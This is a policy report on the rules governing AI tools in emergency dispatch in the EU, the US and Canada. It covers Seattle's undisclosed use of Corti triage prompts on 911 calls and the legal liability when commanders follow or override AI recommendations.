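- It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider if it appears dangerous.
- It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- It must tell its workers and their representatives before introducing the system.
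- It must inform people when the system helps make decisions about them.

A small centre would need more than six months of logs to measure the tool's sensitivity. Keeping the logs longer is sensible, but data protection law requires the service to justify the longer retention.

The duty to inform people is awkward on an emergency line because a recorded notice would use seconds the tool is supposed to save. A notice on the service's website might be a practical alternative, but nobody has yet tested whether regulators would accept it.

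Public bodies must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The assessment describes how and how often the service will use the system, who may be affected and how they could be harmed, who will oversee it, and what the service will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The service then notifies the national regulator. For a call-triage tool, identifying who could be harmed is probably the useful part, because it gives the service a reason to test whether the software misses more cardiac arrests when callers have an accent or speak a second language.

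### Which European duties apply in December 2026

Almost none of the duties just described apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Since February 2025 | AI literacy duty, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
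| Since 2 August 2026 | AI systems that talk to people must make clear that they are AI, unless it is obvious |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems, including emergency-call tools |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as certain medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

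Providers will also have to report serious incidents involving Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

The literacy duty used to require organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now organisations have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, and the amended text expressly does not require any individual to reach a particular level. A dispatch service could probably comply by offering a short general course, which is the kind of training least likely to help someone catch a wrong alert. The stronger requirement that people who oversee high-risk systems be competent starts with the other duties in 2027.

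The deadline for older systems may matter more than the start date. A system on the market before 2 December 2027 does not have to comply until its design changes significantly. If it is meant for public authorities, it must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The European Union dates a system from the first sale of its type and model. A dispatch centre could buy a tool in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027 and have until August 2030 to comply, unless the tool's design changed significantly. That gives vendors a reason to release products early and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would improve the products.

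Some triage software is also a medical device, because it helps diagnose a patient. The draft guidelines leave it unclear whether the AI Act's 2027 or 2028 date applies to such a tool, so a cautious service would plan for 2027. Medical device law and data protection law already apply. Whatever happens to the AI Act, a centre that analyses callers' health information with new technology will normally have to complete a data protection impact assessment before using it.

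### American federal agencies and high-impact AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually known as M-25-21, set the rules for federal agencies. Vought issued the memorandum as director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and it replaced one from the Biden administration. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both memoranda to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics, which may be why minimum safeguards survived the change of president.

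M-25-21 requires safeguards only for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. AI used for safety-critical functions of emergency services, or for patient diagnosis or risk assessment, is presumed to be high-impact. As in Europe, AI can fall into this category even when a human oversees the decision. But "principal basis" is open to dispute in a way that the European category is not.

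In the Copenhagen dispatch trial, dispatchers recognised most flagged cardiac arrests without seeing the alert, so an agency with that tool could plausibly argue that the alert was not the principal basis for sending help. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers usually followed their model, which makes that argument much harder. A tool may therefore become high-impact because staff start to rely on it, and the agency can discover this only after launch.

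Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to high-impact AI. The right-hand column shows what each could mean for a cardiac arrest alert.

| Practice | For a cardiac arrest alert |
|---|---|
| Test before deployment | Run it silently on the centre's own calls, or send recorded calls to the vendor |
| Assess the impact | Compare the expected benefit with current practice; have an uninvolved colleague review the assessment and a named official sign for the risk |
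| Monitor | Check alerts against hospital records, especially after updates |
| Train and assess operators | Drill dispatchers on this tool, repeatedly |
| Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe | Let dispatchers override it; keep the old script ready |
| Offer human review and appeals, when appropriate | Investigate complaints afterwards |
| Take feedback from users and the public | Give dispatchers a quick way to report bad alerts |

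Of these requirements, the impact assessment comes closest to testing whether the tool will improve anything, because the agency has to support the expected benefit with measurements or qualitative analysis. The assessment does not require a trial, so a vendor's accuracy figures might be enough. Appeals were designed for decisions such as refusing a loan, and they do not help a patient whose ambulance came late.

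Vought does not require human approval when there is no time for it. A footnote gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm. This exception would apply to earthquake early warning, but the agency must still decide who oversees the system and who is accountable for it.

An agency can avoid the practices required for high-impact tools if officials decide, with written reasons, that a tool presumed to be high-impact is not. It can also avoid them by running the tool as a pilot of limited scale and duration, which the agency's chief AI officer must certify. People should be able to opt out of a pilot where possible, but it is hardly practical to offer that choice to a caller reporting a collapse.

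The third way is a waiver, which the chief AI officer may grant if meeting a requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer has to base the waiver on a written assessment of the particular system, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. During a hurricane, an agency could use a waiver to deploy a damage-mapping tool that it had not finished testing. Only the chief AI officer can grant one, so an emergency agency needs to know how to reach that person at any hour.

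### How Homeland Security classifies its own tools

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, publishes an inventory of its AI uses. In January 2026 it listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Officials had decided that another 46 were not high-impact, even though they belonged to categories presumed to be high-impact. In most of those cases, the department's reason was that the tool only supported a decision.

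Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring high-impact tools up to the minimum practices or stop using them. Homeland Security posted its updated inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that the department had filled in most of the missing information on safeguards. More than 50 uses remained high-impact. Customs and Border Protection downgraded one tool without giving a reason and deleted its earlier record of the tool's safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, complained that the department's records on a tool contain less information after it lowers the tool's risk rating.

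These totals cover the whole department, and FedScoop does not break them down for FEMA. Its most relevant example is the Coast Guard's FLIR 280 HD, a high-impact tool for detecting people in distress in the water. The earlier inventory listed it as a pilot, but it had been operational since September 2024. The Coast Guard has since retired it. If the inventory can be wrong about whether a rescue tool is in regular use, outsiders cannot rely on it to learn which safeguards apply.

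The Department of the Interior's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* lists no high-impact uses, although the department fights wildfires on large areas of federal land. Either the department uses no AI as a principal basis for safety decisions, or it regards its forecasting tools as only supporting those decisions.

### State laws, grants and the FEMA Review Council

M-25-21 binds federal agencies, not states, counties, cities or the government of the District of Columbia. Local agencies answer nearly all American emergency calls, so it does not bind the agencies that employ most dispatchers.

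State law fills the gap unevenly. Texas passed two relevant laws in 2025. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires public agencies, including local ones, to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. That covers a voice agent on a non-emergency line but probably not an alert that only the dispatcher sees. Senate Bill 1964 directs the state's information technology department to write a code of ethics for state and local bodies and minimum standards for "heightened scrutiny" systems, which are meant to make, or be a controlling factor in, important decisions about access to government services. A cardiac arrest alert that dispatchers can ignore might not qualify.

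Montana's 2025 House Bill 178 requires a responsible person to review AI recommendations that could affect someone's rights, duties or privileges. It is unclear whether a place in the ambulance queue counts as any of these. The Onondaga County dispatchers' lawsuit may help establish how far New York law protects public employees' work from AI. Some cities have their own rules, such as Seattle's surveillance ordinance.

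Washington can also influence local agencies through the conditions on federal grants, which mostly concern purchasing in general. An agency that buys an AI tool with a federal grant normally has to hold a fair competition, and cannot spend the money on certain Chinese telecommunications and video surveillance equipment, which could rule out some cameras for detecting smoke. Recipients must also comply with Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin. It is less clear how Title VI applies when a speech recogniser fails on some accents without anyone intending it. None of these conditions requires an agency to test whether the tool works.

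The federal government could also use grants to discourage state regulation. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to consider making discretionary grants conditional on states not passing or enforcing AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. In the same order, he told officials drafting a national law not to override state rules on how state governments buy and use AI, so laws like Montana's should be safer than laws that regulate AI companies.

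The FEMA Review Council, which President Trump created to examine the agency, approved its final report on 7 May 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Its first recommendation would have state, local, tribal and territorial governments lead disaster response, with the federal government in support. *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (NSDA, 2026) lists measures under this recommendation, including national capability standards, training that can reach more people, exercise standards, and making emergency management more of a profession. None of those headings mentions AI. The recommendation could still affect AI a good deal, because it would move decisions from an agency that M-25-21 covers to governments that it doesn't. If the capability standards go ahead, they would be a good place to require agencies to show that they can work when their software fails.

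### Canada, England and the professional bodies

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in place since 2019, requires federal departments to complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment before using a system to make or support an administrative decision. The assessment is a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive doesn't apply to local services, so it doesn't cover Peel Regional Police's AI agent for non-emergency calls. But the questionnaire is public, and a local service could fill it in voluntarily.

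In England, the health service's clinical safety standards are closer to what emergency dispatch needs, although they were written for health software in general. Under DCB0160, an organisation that introduces such software must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. A companion standard, DCB0129, requires the manufacturer to do the same for the product. An ambulance service would have to write down what happens when the software misses a cardiac arrest, and a named clinician would have to approve that assessment.

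Professional bodies have published less guidance specifically on AI. APCO International's standard is still in preparation, and NASEMSO's advice is voluntary. The National Fire Protection Association's standard for emergency communications, NFPA 1225, sets targets for dispatch centres, such as answering 90% of emergency calls within 15 seconds. A centre that lets an AI agent answer calls when its operators are busy must decide whether those calls count towards the target. If they do, the centre could meet the target while callers wait just as long for a person.

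### The same tool in three agencies

Suppose three agencies want to introduce the same cardiac arrest alert in January 2027: a public dispatch centre in an EU country, a US national park's emergency communications centre, and a county 911 centre in Texas.

| | EU dispatch centre | US national park | Texas county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main AI rule | AI Act, point 5(d) | M-25-21 | State law |
| Likely class | High-risk | Presumed high-impact | Possibly none |
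| AI-specific steps before the first live call | Measures to support staff literacy | Testing, impact assessment and signature, operator training, plans for monitoring, oversight, review and feedback | Check whether the state's "heightened scrutiny" standards apply |
| Other legal steps | Data protection assessment; check medical device status | Privacy review and security authorisation; check medical device status | Purchasing rules; check medical device status |
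| Way out | Exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, unlikely here | Written determination, pilot or waiver | Not needed if no standard applies |
| Next deadline | December 2027, or August 2030 for an unchanged older design | None; duties apply now | Depends on the state |

On paper, the park has the most to do. It handles so few calls that a silent test could take decades, so it would have to rely on recordings from elsewhere, pool its calls with other federal centres or call the project a pilot. Its officials could also avoid the seven practices altogether by deciding that the alert only supports the dispatcher, as Homeland Security did with many of its tools.

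The European centre can start with much less paperwork in January, but it should not sign a long contract on the assumption that this will last. If the vendor redesigns the tool in 2028, the full duties will apply, and the centre will need logs, documentation and accuracy figures that only the vendor can supply. The centre should require them in the contract now.

Nobody outside the county has to check the vendor's claims, so that work is left to the county. Its medical director still approves the dispatch script, and the county can attach any conditions it likes to the purchase. It could copy the federal list into the contract, require a silent test before the first payment, and ask one official to accept the remaining risk in writing.

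## What happened when Seattle used AI on its 911 medical calls?

The Seattle Fire Department used AI to advise dispatchers on live 911 medical calls for two and a half years before the public found out. At that point, the department could not show whether the AI had left callers better or worse off. The software, made by the Danish company Corti, suggests which callers should speak to a nurse instead of getting an ambulance straight away. Seattle's surveillance law may have required a public review before the department used the software, but no review took place. Most of the public record comes from The Seattle Times, which first described the system in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026).

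### Learning from recorded calls

Corti supplied the cardiac arrest software for the Copenhagen trial, which Michael Sayre, the Seattle Fire Department's medical director, co-authored. The company also began with cardiac arrest in Seattle, where it ran its software on the city's calls before the pandemic to see whether it could detect the symptoms. In a data-sharing agreement signed in 2019, the company and the department stated that the application "trains itself by listening to actual calls". Corti says it does not own the Seattle data and may not use them to train models for other customers.

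In the same year, a technology officer in the city government warned the department in a memo that using AI on medical calls could lead to unfair treatment of some groups of callers. She recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public. The department apparently did almost nothing to follow them, and her memo became news only in November 2026.

At first the risk to callers was low because a mistake by the AI could not delay an ambulance. Around 2019 the department rebuilt its call-taking process with custom Corti software, but according to Assistant Chief Chris Lombard, it used the AI only to check completed calls. Staff can review a small percentage of medical calls, while the AI can check many more for questions that a dispatcher forgot to ask. Boston's ambulance service has used Corti in the same way.

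In a 2021 press release from Corti, Seattle's lead dispatcher, Hilton Almond, looked forward to a feature that might help dispatchers detect cardiac arrests early. The AI that eventually reached live calls was instead meant to identify callers who were not very ill. The Copenhagen results are of little help in judging that use. A false cardiac arrest alert can send an ambulance unnecessarily, while a false nurse-line prompt can keep one from someone who needs it.

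### The nurse line and the death of Pamela Hogan

The nurse line opened in 2022, nearly two years before the AI prompts. American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs it from Texas. Its nurses can give advice, arrange a video appointment, send the caller to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. Beekman reported in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that the department also changed AMR's contract when the line opened. Ambulances ordered by nurses no longer had to arrive within the city's time limits, and the city stopped tracking how long they took.

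Lisa Herbold, who then chaired the city council's public safety committee, supported the nurse line but did not know about the looser rules. Beekman reports in *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight* that Herbold also did not know most callers sent to the nurses would still go to hospital by ambulance. The council never formally reviewed the contract changes.

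Later that year Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree, called 911 and reached the nurse line. She called 911 back several times but waited more than ten hours for an ambulance. She was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate sued the city and AMR, alleging that she never received care. Both denied the allegations, partly because it is unclear when Hogan died and whether the wait caused her death. AMR settled in the summer of 2026.

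The AI's live prompts could not have contributed to this death because they began in December 2023, after Hogan's call. Dispatchers may already have been using Corti's call-taking software when Hogan called, but according to the department, the AI was then checking only completed calls. Some accounts nevertheless blame the AI. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls*, an entry in an international incident database, states that the AI contributed to at least one wrongful death lawsuit. The database labels that text as AI-generated.

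The case still matters for judging the prompts because the rules that allowed Hogan's wait remain in force and now apply to callers whom dispatchers divert on the AI's suggestion.

### What the prompts changed

Corti's AI listens to every 911 medical call in Seattle. When a call seems suitable for the nurse line, a message appears on the dispatcher's screen. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins told council members that the message depends on the caller's words, pace and tone. The department wanted the prompts to make dispatchers more consistent, because they were sending callers to the nurse line at different rates.

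In a 2024 Corti press release, Sayre credited the technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. A department spokesperson corrected the figure to 32% in May 2026. Even the lower figure is hard to interpret. Scoggins told the council's public safety committee that the number of calls was rising rapidly, KIRO 7 reported, and this could explain part of the increase. The figure also counts everyone dispatchers diverted, including any who needed an ambulance at once.

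The hoped-for consistency did not appear, as Sayre acknowledged at a symposium in 2025. Diversions can rise without dispatchers becoming more consistent. For example, if one dispatcher sends 5% of callers to the nurse line and another sends 10%, prompts that raise both rates by 32% would bring them to 6.6% and 13.2%, widening the gap. Dispatchers who already like the nurse line may also be the most willing to accept a prompt.

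Sayre nevertheless told the symposium that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it on more serious calls. The figures do not support that. A rise in diversions suggests that dispatchers act on the prompts, but it does not show whether the prompts are right, and the department had missed the one goal it had set.

Lombard said the department had no metrics to share on whether the AI improved outcomes for callers. The department pays Corti about $260,000 a year but could not give a detailed account of the spending. Since most people on the nurse line still end up in an ambulance, the number of diversions doesn't show how many ambulance trips the city avoided.

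### Disclosure in June 2026

The department confirmed the live prompts in late May, two months after The Seattle Times started asking, and the newspaper published its story on 14 June. Corti had already advertised its work in Seattle repeatedly, and The Urbanist had mentioned a Fire Department test of Corti in an article on the city's AI pilots. In 2025 the department also demonstrated the technology to visitors from Dallas, Alaska, Taiwan and the Coast Guard. But it did not tell callers about the system or post a notice on its website.

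The department's main defence is that dispatchers keep "the ultimate authority" over each call, in Lombard's words, and that it does not penalise them for ignoring a prompt. Corti likewise says its software supports clinical judgment rather than replacing it. There is also a reasonable case for the nurse line itself, because the city has a limited number of ambulances and one carrying someone with a minor complaint is not free for a person who has stopped breathing. Emergency care experts told Beekman that such lines can work if they have safeguards.

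Dispatchers' freedom to ignore the prompts is a safeguard, but Emily Brice of Northwest Health Law Advocates, a nonprofit, warned that rewarding them for agreeing with the AI could erode it. The department cannot credit the prompts with a large rise in diversions and also treat them as having little influence on dispatchers. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers were just as free to disagree, and they followed the model four times in five. Dispatchers also can't correct errors they have no way of noticing, and nobody tells Seattle's dispatchers how a call ended once it has gone to Texas.

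Critics objected mostly to the secrecy and the lack of checks. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said that a caller wrongly sent out of the 911 system "has a right to know how it happened", and pointed out that people in a medical emergency have no other number to call. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer who directs a law and policy clinic at the same university, does not oppose using AI on 911 calls but thought its governance was far too weak for the stakes. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist there, said it was not clear whether the system was good or bad, which is the fairest conclusion from the published evidence.

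### The council's questions in September

Councilmember Bob Kettle, who chairs the public safety committee, called fire officials to a meeting in September. He told Beekman afterwards that the main task was to better oversee the ambulances that nurses order, including by tracking how long people wait. Scoggins had told the committee that AMR was responsible for tracking such calls, because "they are now out of our system".

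Some other cities already do this tracking. Some also hold nurse-ordered ambulances to time limits, or automatically raise the priority of one that is running late. Seattle would need AMR's agreement, and AMR had signed a new five-year contract in September 2025. Scoggins said the department had not yet asked.

Officials also told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the AI program, but did not immediately give details. The university's researchers will struggle to evaluate it without records from AMR or the hospitals, because the city does not know what happened to the people it diverted.

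### The August assessment of a different product

The city published an assessment of a Corti product during these months, but not of the 911 prompts. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), dated 31 August, covers Corti Assistant, an app that transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. A language model then picks out the medical details, and the crew checks them and pastes them into the patient's record.

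| | 911 prompts | Corti Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| In use | Since December 2023 | Pilot of at least six months from August 2026 |
| Do people know? | Callers get no notice | Crews tell patients before starting |
| Can they refuse? | No | Yes |
| Public assessment before the June disclosure | None | Not yet in use |
| Likely result of an error | A delayed ambulance | A wrong entry in the record, if the crew misses it |

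The department has therefore taken more care over the less dangerous tool. But it did so after promising to be open about AI from then on, and Lombard had cited note-taking as one project going through the full city process.

That process has weaknesses. One question on the form is about metrics for how the department will analyse the data, but the answer includes none. Crews are to tell patients that none of their information "will be stored or accessed outside of where your official medical record exists", but according to the same assessment, Corti stores and processes the data in its own cloud before deleting them. The script is probably a clumsy simplification, but a patient could fairly call it untrue. Publishing the assessment at least lets people outside the department notice the problem.

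### The memo and the surveillance ordinance

The 2019 memo became public on 5 November 2026. Its author worried that racial or gender bias could affect life-or-death decisions, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that the memo also covered accents and disabilities, and that experts now want the department to suspend the AI until a public evaluation is complete.

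Research since 2019 has strengthened the warning about accents. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) describes a University of Washington study in which models from Google and OpenAI scored American and British speakers above Chinese and Nigerian speakers who read the same script. Those models were marking interviews and tests, so the result is a reason to test Corti's software but not evidence that it is biased. The linguist Emily Bender's newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, argues that nobody can be sure a speech system will work unless they have tested it on all the kinds of speakers who may call.

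In Seattle, bias in the software could make a caller more or less likely to get an ambulance. If the software recognizes so little of a caller's speech that it never raises a prompt, an ambulance is more likely. If it misses "chest pain" but picks up "sore shoulder", the caller may end up talking to a nurse instead. Pace and tone are another risk, because someone who speaks slowly after an old stroke, or who stays calm when frightened, may sound less ill than they are.

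It is less certain whether the city broke its own law. The surveillance ordinance, Seattle City Council's *CB 118930* (2017), governs how city departments acquire and use surveillance technology and requires the council to approve a surveillance impact report. *An Ordinance relating to surveillance technology implementation*, a City of Seattle bill on police cameras, restates this requirement. The law covers technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. Hutson told Beekman, "I don't know how you escape a surveillance review."

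The city's treatment of an older system supports Hutson. The Fire Department's computer-aided dispatch software recommends which vehicles to send, based on the caller's location and reported problem. The city auditor examined it as a surveillance technology in *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia and Jones, 2022). It was still on the city's list of surveillance technologies when the Corti prompts began, although it analyzes the caller much less than software that listens to the voice. The city's technology department removed it in September 2024 after deciding that it did not meet the definition (Stepper, Alderson and Jones, 2024, *2023 Annual Surveillance Technology Usage Review*). The Fire Department could use that decision to argue that dispatch tools now fall outside the law, but the argument is weaker for December 2023, when the older system was still on the list.

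### What a protocol, a metric and a review needed to contain

A protocol for the prompts would have first named the callers whom nobody could divert, whatever the software suggested, such as those with chest pain or trouble breathing. Each prompt would have appeared only after the dispatcher had asked the questions that rule out an emergency, because an early prompt may cut the questioning short. Dispatchers could have ignored a prompt without explanation but would have had to give a reason for accepting one, because wrongly accepting a prompt is more dangerous than wrongly ignoring one. Anyone who called 911 again would have gone back to a dispatcher for a fresh assessment. A request for an ambulance that had waited longer than a set time would have moved up the queue automatically. Those last two rules, which don't require AI, might have helped Hogan.

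The most useful metrics would have been the share of diverted callers who turned out to need urgent care and how long they waited for it. A problem could easily go unnoticed in a city-wide total. Suppose dispatchers divert 5,000 callers a year after a 32% rise, so about 1,200 of them are extra, and one diverted caller in 200 is normally seriously ill. That would mean 25 serious cases a year. If the extra callers were twice as likely to be seriously ill, the total would be only 31, and chance could produce that difference.

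The department would therefore have had to report separately on callers diverted after a prompt, callers diverted without one, and callers who got an ambulance even though the AI had suggested the nurse line. Hiding a random half of the prompts, a method Sayre knew from the Copenhagen trial, would have given a clearer answer.

A public review could have followed the template the Seattle Fire Department used for its aerial cameras. The department's *2026 Surveillance Impact Report* includes privacy, costs, racial equity and public comment. Under the *Surveillance Impact Report Executive Summary*, the vendor has limited access to city data and supervisors are responsible for compliance. A review of the prompts would also have needed error rates for callers with different accents, languages and disabilities. The department could have measured these before any caller was at risk, by running the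 prompts on the recordings it was already using to check completed calls.

The review should also have examined what happened to callers after they were transferred to Texas, and the contract that ended the tracking of waits. If the council had held a review when the prompts began, it would have had 21 months to ask for tracking before the city signed AMR's new contract.

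## Who is legally liable when an AI recommendation is followed or overridden?

In the United States, often nobody is liable. American law protects many emergency decisions even when the people who made them were careless, so a commander who follows or overrides an AI recommendation is unlikely to be personally liable. The agency may be liable if its staff broke a specific order, were grossly negligent or took on a duty to a particular person. The vendor has fewer protections, but a claimant usually has to prove that the product was defective. European law makes it easier to sue the vendor and, in Germany at least, the agency.

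No court appears to have decided a claim for injury caused by AI advice in an emergency response. The lawsuit over Pamela Hogan's death in Seattle concerned a call made before the AI prompts began. The ambulance contractor's settlement was confidential, according to EMS1's *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman's 10-hour ambulance wait* (2026), and settlements don't set precedents. Lawyers therefore must reason from older cases about wildfires and 911 calls.

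### Four cases

Suppose a fire-spread tool recommends that an American county evacuate the fictional district of Millbrook, home to 3,000 people, by its north road. The advice may be sound or bad, and the incident commander may follow it or override it. Advice is sound if the data available at the time justified it. If the tool correctly estimated a 60% chance that the fire would reach Millbrook, its advice was sound even if the fire stopped short.

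Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, acted less carefully than a reasonable person would have in the same position, and so caused them harm. Courts make allowance for emergencies, so they compare a commander who had four minutes to decide with a reasonable commander given the same amount of time. The table shows what a claimant would have to prove before any immunity becomes relevant.

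| | Against the commander | Against the county | Against the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound advice followed.** A resident dies in a crash while leaving. | Careless handling of the evacuation, such as sending fire engines against the traffic | Carelessness by an employee, such as a bus driver | A defect that contributed to the crash, which is unlikely |
| **Sound advice overridden.** Fire kills a resident at home. | A reasonable commander would have ordered people out, and the order would have saved this resident | The same, or staff lost the recommendation before it reached the commander | A defect in the display led the commander to miss or disbelieve the advice |
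| **Bad advice followed.** Fire kills a driver on the north road, and Millbrook survives. | The commander relied on the forecast despite signs that it was wrong | The county used a tool it had not tested or knew to be faulty | The tool was defective, and the defect caused the death |
| **Bad advice overridden.** Nobody is hurt. | No claim without an injury | No claim without an injury | No claim by residents; the county may have one under its contract |

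The commander who overrides sound advice is the most exposed to liability, because the log contains a timed recommendation that turned out to be right. But the family of a resident who died must show that the override was unreasonable given what the commander knew at the time, which might include a string of false alarms or a field report that contradicted the recommendation. They must also show that an evacuation order would have saved the resident. During the Eaton fire, sending an alert took 25 minutes after commanders had chosen the zones. At that pace, an order would have come too late for a resident whose house caught fire 20 minutes after the override.

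When the commander follows bad advice, liability depends largely on what anyone checked. If the wind data on the screen were six hours old and nobody asked about them, the driver's family has a good argument that the commander acted unreasonably. If the data were fresh and the error was in the model, the commander probably acted reasonably, and the vendor is the more natural defendant.

A commander who overrides bad advice from an AI tool is seldom sued, even if the decision was a hunch, because negligence law compensates people only for actual injuries. A lawsuit is more likely if the commander sends everyone down an even worse road than the one the tool recommended and someone dies there. The family would have to show that the commander's choice of road was careless, and the tool's mistake would hardly matter.

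A county might also face a claim for having no AI tool at all. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for coal barges lost in a gale, because the tugs had no working radios that could have picked up the storm forecast. Most tugs then did not carry radios, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device. This argument would be hard to win today for evacuation software, since there is almost no evidence that it improves decisions. Courts also tend to protect a government's choices about what to buy, so a private ambulance company might be an easier target than a county.

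### Duties to the public and duties to a caller

Many American states apply some form of the public duty doctrine, under which an individual cannot sue the government for breaching a duty it owes to the public as a whole rather than to that individual.

The Washington Supreme Court's *Norg v. City of Seattle* (2023) shows a limit of the doctrine in that state. Delaura Norg called 911 for her husband, who was having a heart attack, and gave the right address, three blocks from a fire station. The crews assumed the call came from a nearby nursing home and drove past the Norgs' building to get there. They reached him about 16 minutes after the call began. He survived, allegedly with brain damage.

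The court ruled that once the city had begun responding to the Norgs' call, it owed them reasonable care, as a private rescuer would. The doctrine covers only obligations that statutes or ordinances create for the public in general. The Norgs still had to prove carelessness, causation and damages. The vote was 5–4, according to MRSC's *A Duty to All is a Duty to No One* (2023), a guide for local governments. The court distinguished an earlier case in which a county had owed no duty to a caller who gave an address and hung up before asking for help or hearing that any was coming.

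Deciding whether to evacuate 3,000 people looks like a duty to the public, so a Millbrook resident who never heard from the county would probably lose a lawsuit against it in a state that applies the doctrine strictly. If a dispatcher had told a 911 caller that the map showed no danger, that caller would have a much better claim, because the dispatcher dealt with them directly. It is unclear whether reassurance from an AI agent on a non-emergency line would have the same effect, but a county would be wise to assume that it would.

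### Immunity for judgments

Even where a duty exists, the government may be immune. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but it excludes "discretionary" functions. In *Berkovitz* (1988) and *Gaubert* (1991), the Supreme Court set out a test with two steps:

1. Did a statute, regulation or policy tell the employee exactly what to do? If so, there was no choice to protect, and the lawsuit can go ahead.
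2. If the employee had a choice, was it the kind that involves weighing public policy, such as safety against cost? If so, the government is immune, even if the employee chose badly.

Wildfire decisions usually pass both steps. In *Knezovich v. United States* (2023), the Tenth Circuit held that the Forest Service was immune for its response to a fire because the response called for judgment. In *Schurg v. United States* (2023), the Ninth Circuit ruled against Montana landowners who complained that the service had failed in its duty to consult them about firefighting on or near their property. If Millbrook were next to a national forest and a federal commander made the decision, the government would probably be immune whether the commander had overridden sound advice or followed bad advice. Nobody could sue the commander personally, because claims for ordinary negligence by federal employees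 go against the government.

States have their own immunity rules. Advocate's *Immunities for California public entities and their employees* explains that California officials are immune for discretionary acts, even allegedly malicious ones, but liable for carelessness in "ministerial" tasks, which leave no room for judgment. Choosing to evacuate Millbrook is discretionary, but entering its zone number into the alerting system is probably ministerial, so a typing error could carry more legal risk than the decision to evacuate.

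### Call centres and gross negligence

Many states also protect emergency call centres by statute. In the leading California case, *Eastburn v. Regional Fire Protection Authority* (2003), a three-year-old suffered an electric shock in the bath. Her parents called 911 but said the dispatcher failed to send help. The California Supreme Court held that dispatchers and the agencies that employ them are liable only for bad faith or gross negligence, which it defined as "the want of even scant care" or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct. The parents also said the dispatcher had put them on hold, but the court thought this fell well short of that standard.

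Under that standard, a dispatcher who considers an alert and wrongly rejects it would nearly always be safe from liability. A dispatcher who mutes every alert for a shift because the noise is annoying might be liable, as might a supervisor who keeps a hazard map on display after the vendor has warned that it has stopped updating.

*Eastburn* also limited claims over a public agency's own failings, and this consequence matters more for AI. The family had also complained about staffing, training and guidelines. A Californian public agency is liable for its own failings only where a statute makes it liable, and the court found none that covered 911 calls. Otherwise the claimant has to show that an employee was personally at fault. Buying an untested tool, setting its threshold badly and not training staff to use it are failings of the agency. They are the mistakes most particular to AI, and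 they seem to be the hardest to sue over in California. If an AI agent on a non-emergency line missed a heart attack with no dispatcher listening, the patient's family might find no employee to blame.

Other states are still working out how far their protection goes. In February 2026 the family of Alecia Lindsay, who froze to death in Anchorage, sued the city over a dispatcher's alleged failure to recognise an emergency and a delay of more than an hour. The case depends on whether Alaska law shields dispatchers from negligence claims, according to KTUU's *A 31-year-old woman froze to death* (2026). The case doesn't appear to involve AI, but the ruling would affect any Alaskan dispatcher who uses it.

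### Can a mandatory AI protocol remove the protection?

A protocol can remove immunity if it takes away the choice that the immunity protects. The best guide is the Sixth Circuit's *American Reliable Insurance Company v. United States* (2024), because one of the rules in dispute required staff to use decision software.

In November 2016 a fire spread from Great Smoky Mountains National Park into Gatlinburg, Tennessee, and the surrounding county. It killed 14 people and destroyed more than 2,500 structures. Insurers that had paid for the damage sued the government, alleging that the park had broken its own rules in four ways.

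| Rule | Could the claim proceed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The incident commander and the duty officer must be different people | Yes, 2–1 | A specific order that left no choice |
| Staff must monitor the fire | No, 3–0 | Staff could choose how and how often |
| Staff must use the Wildland Fire Decision Support System | No, 2–1 | Mandatory, but largely a record of discretionary decisions |
| The park must notify neighbours whom the fire could affect | Yes, for now | The park first had to assess the danger |

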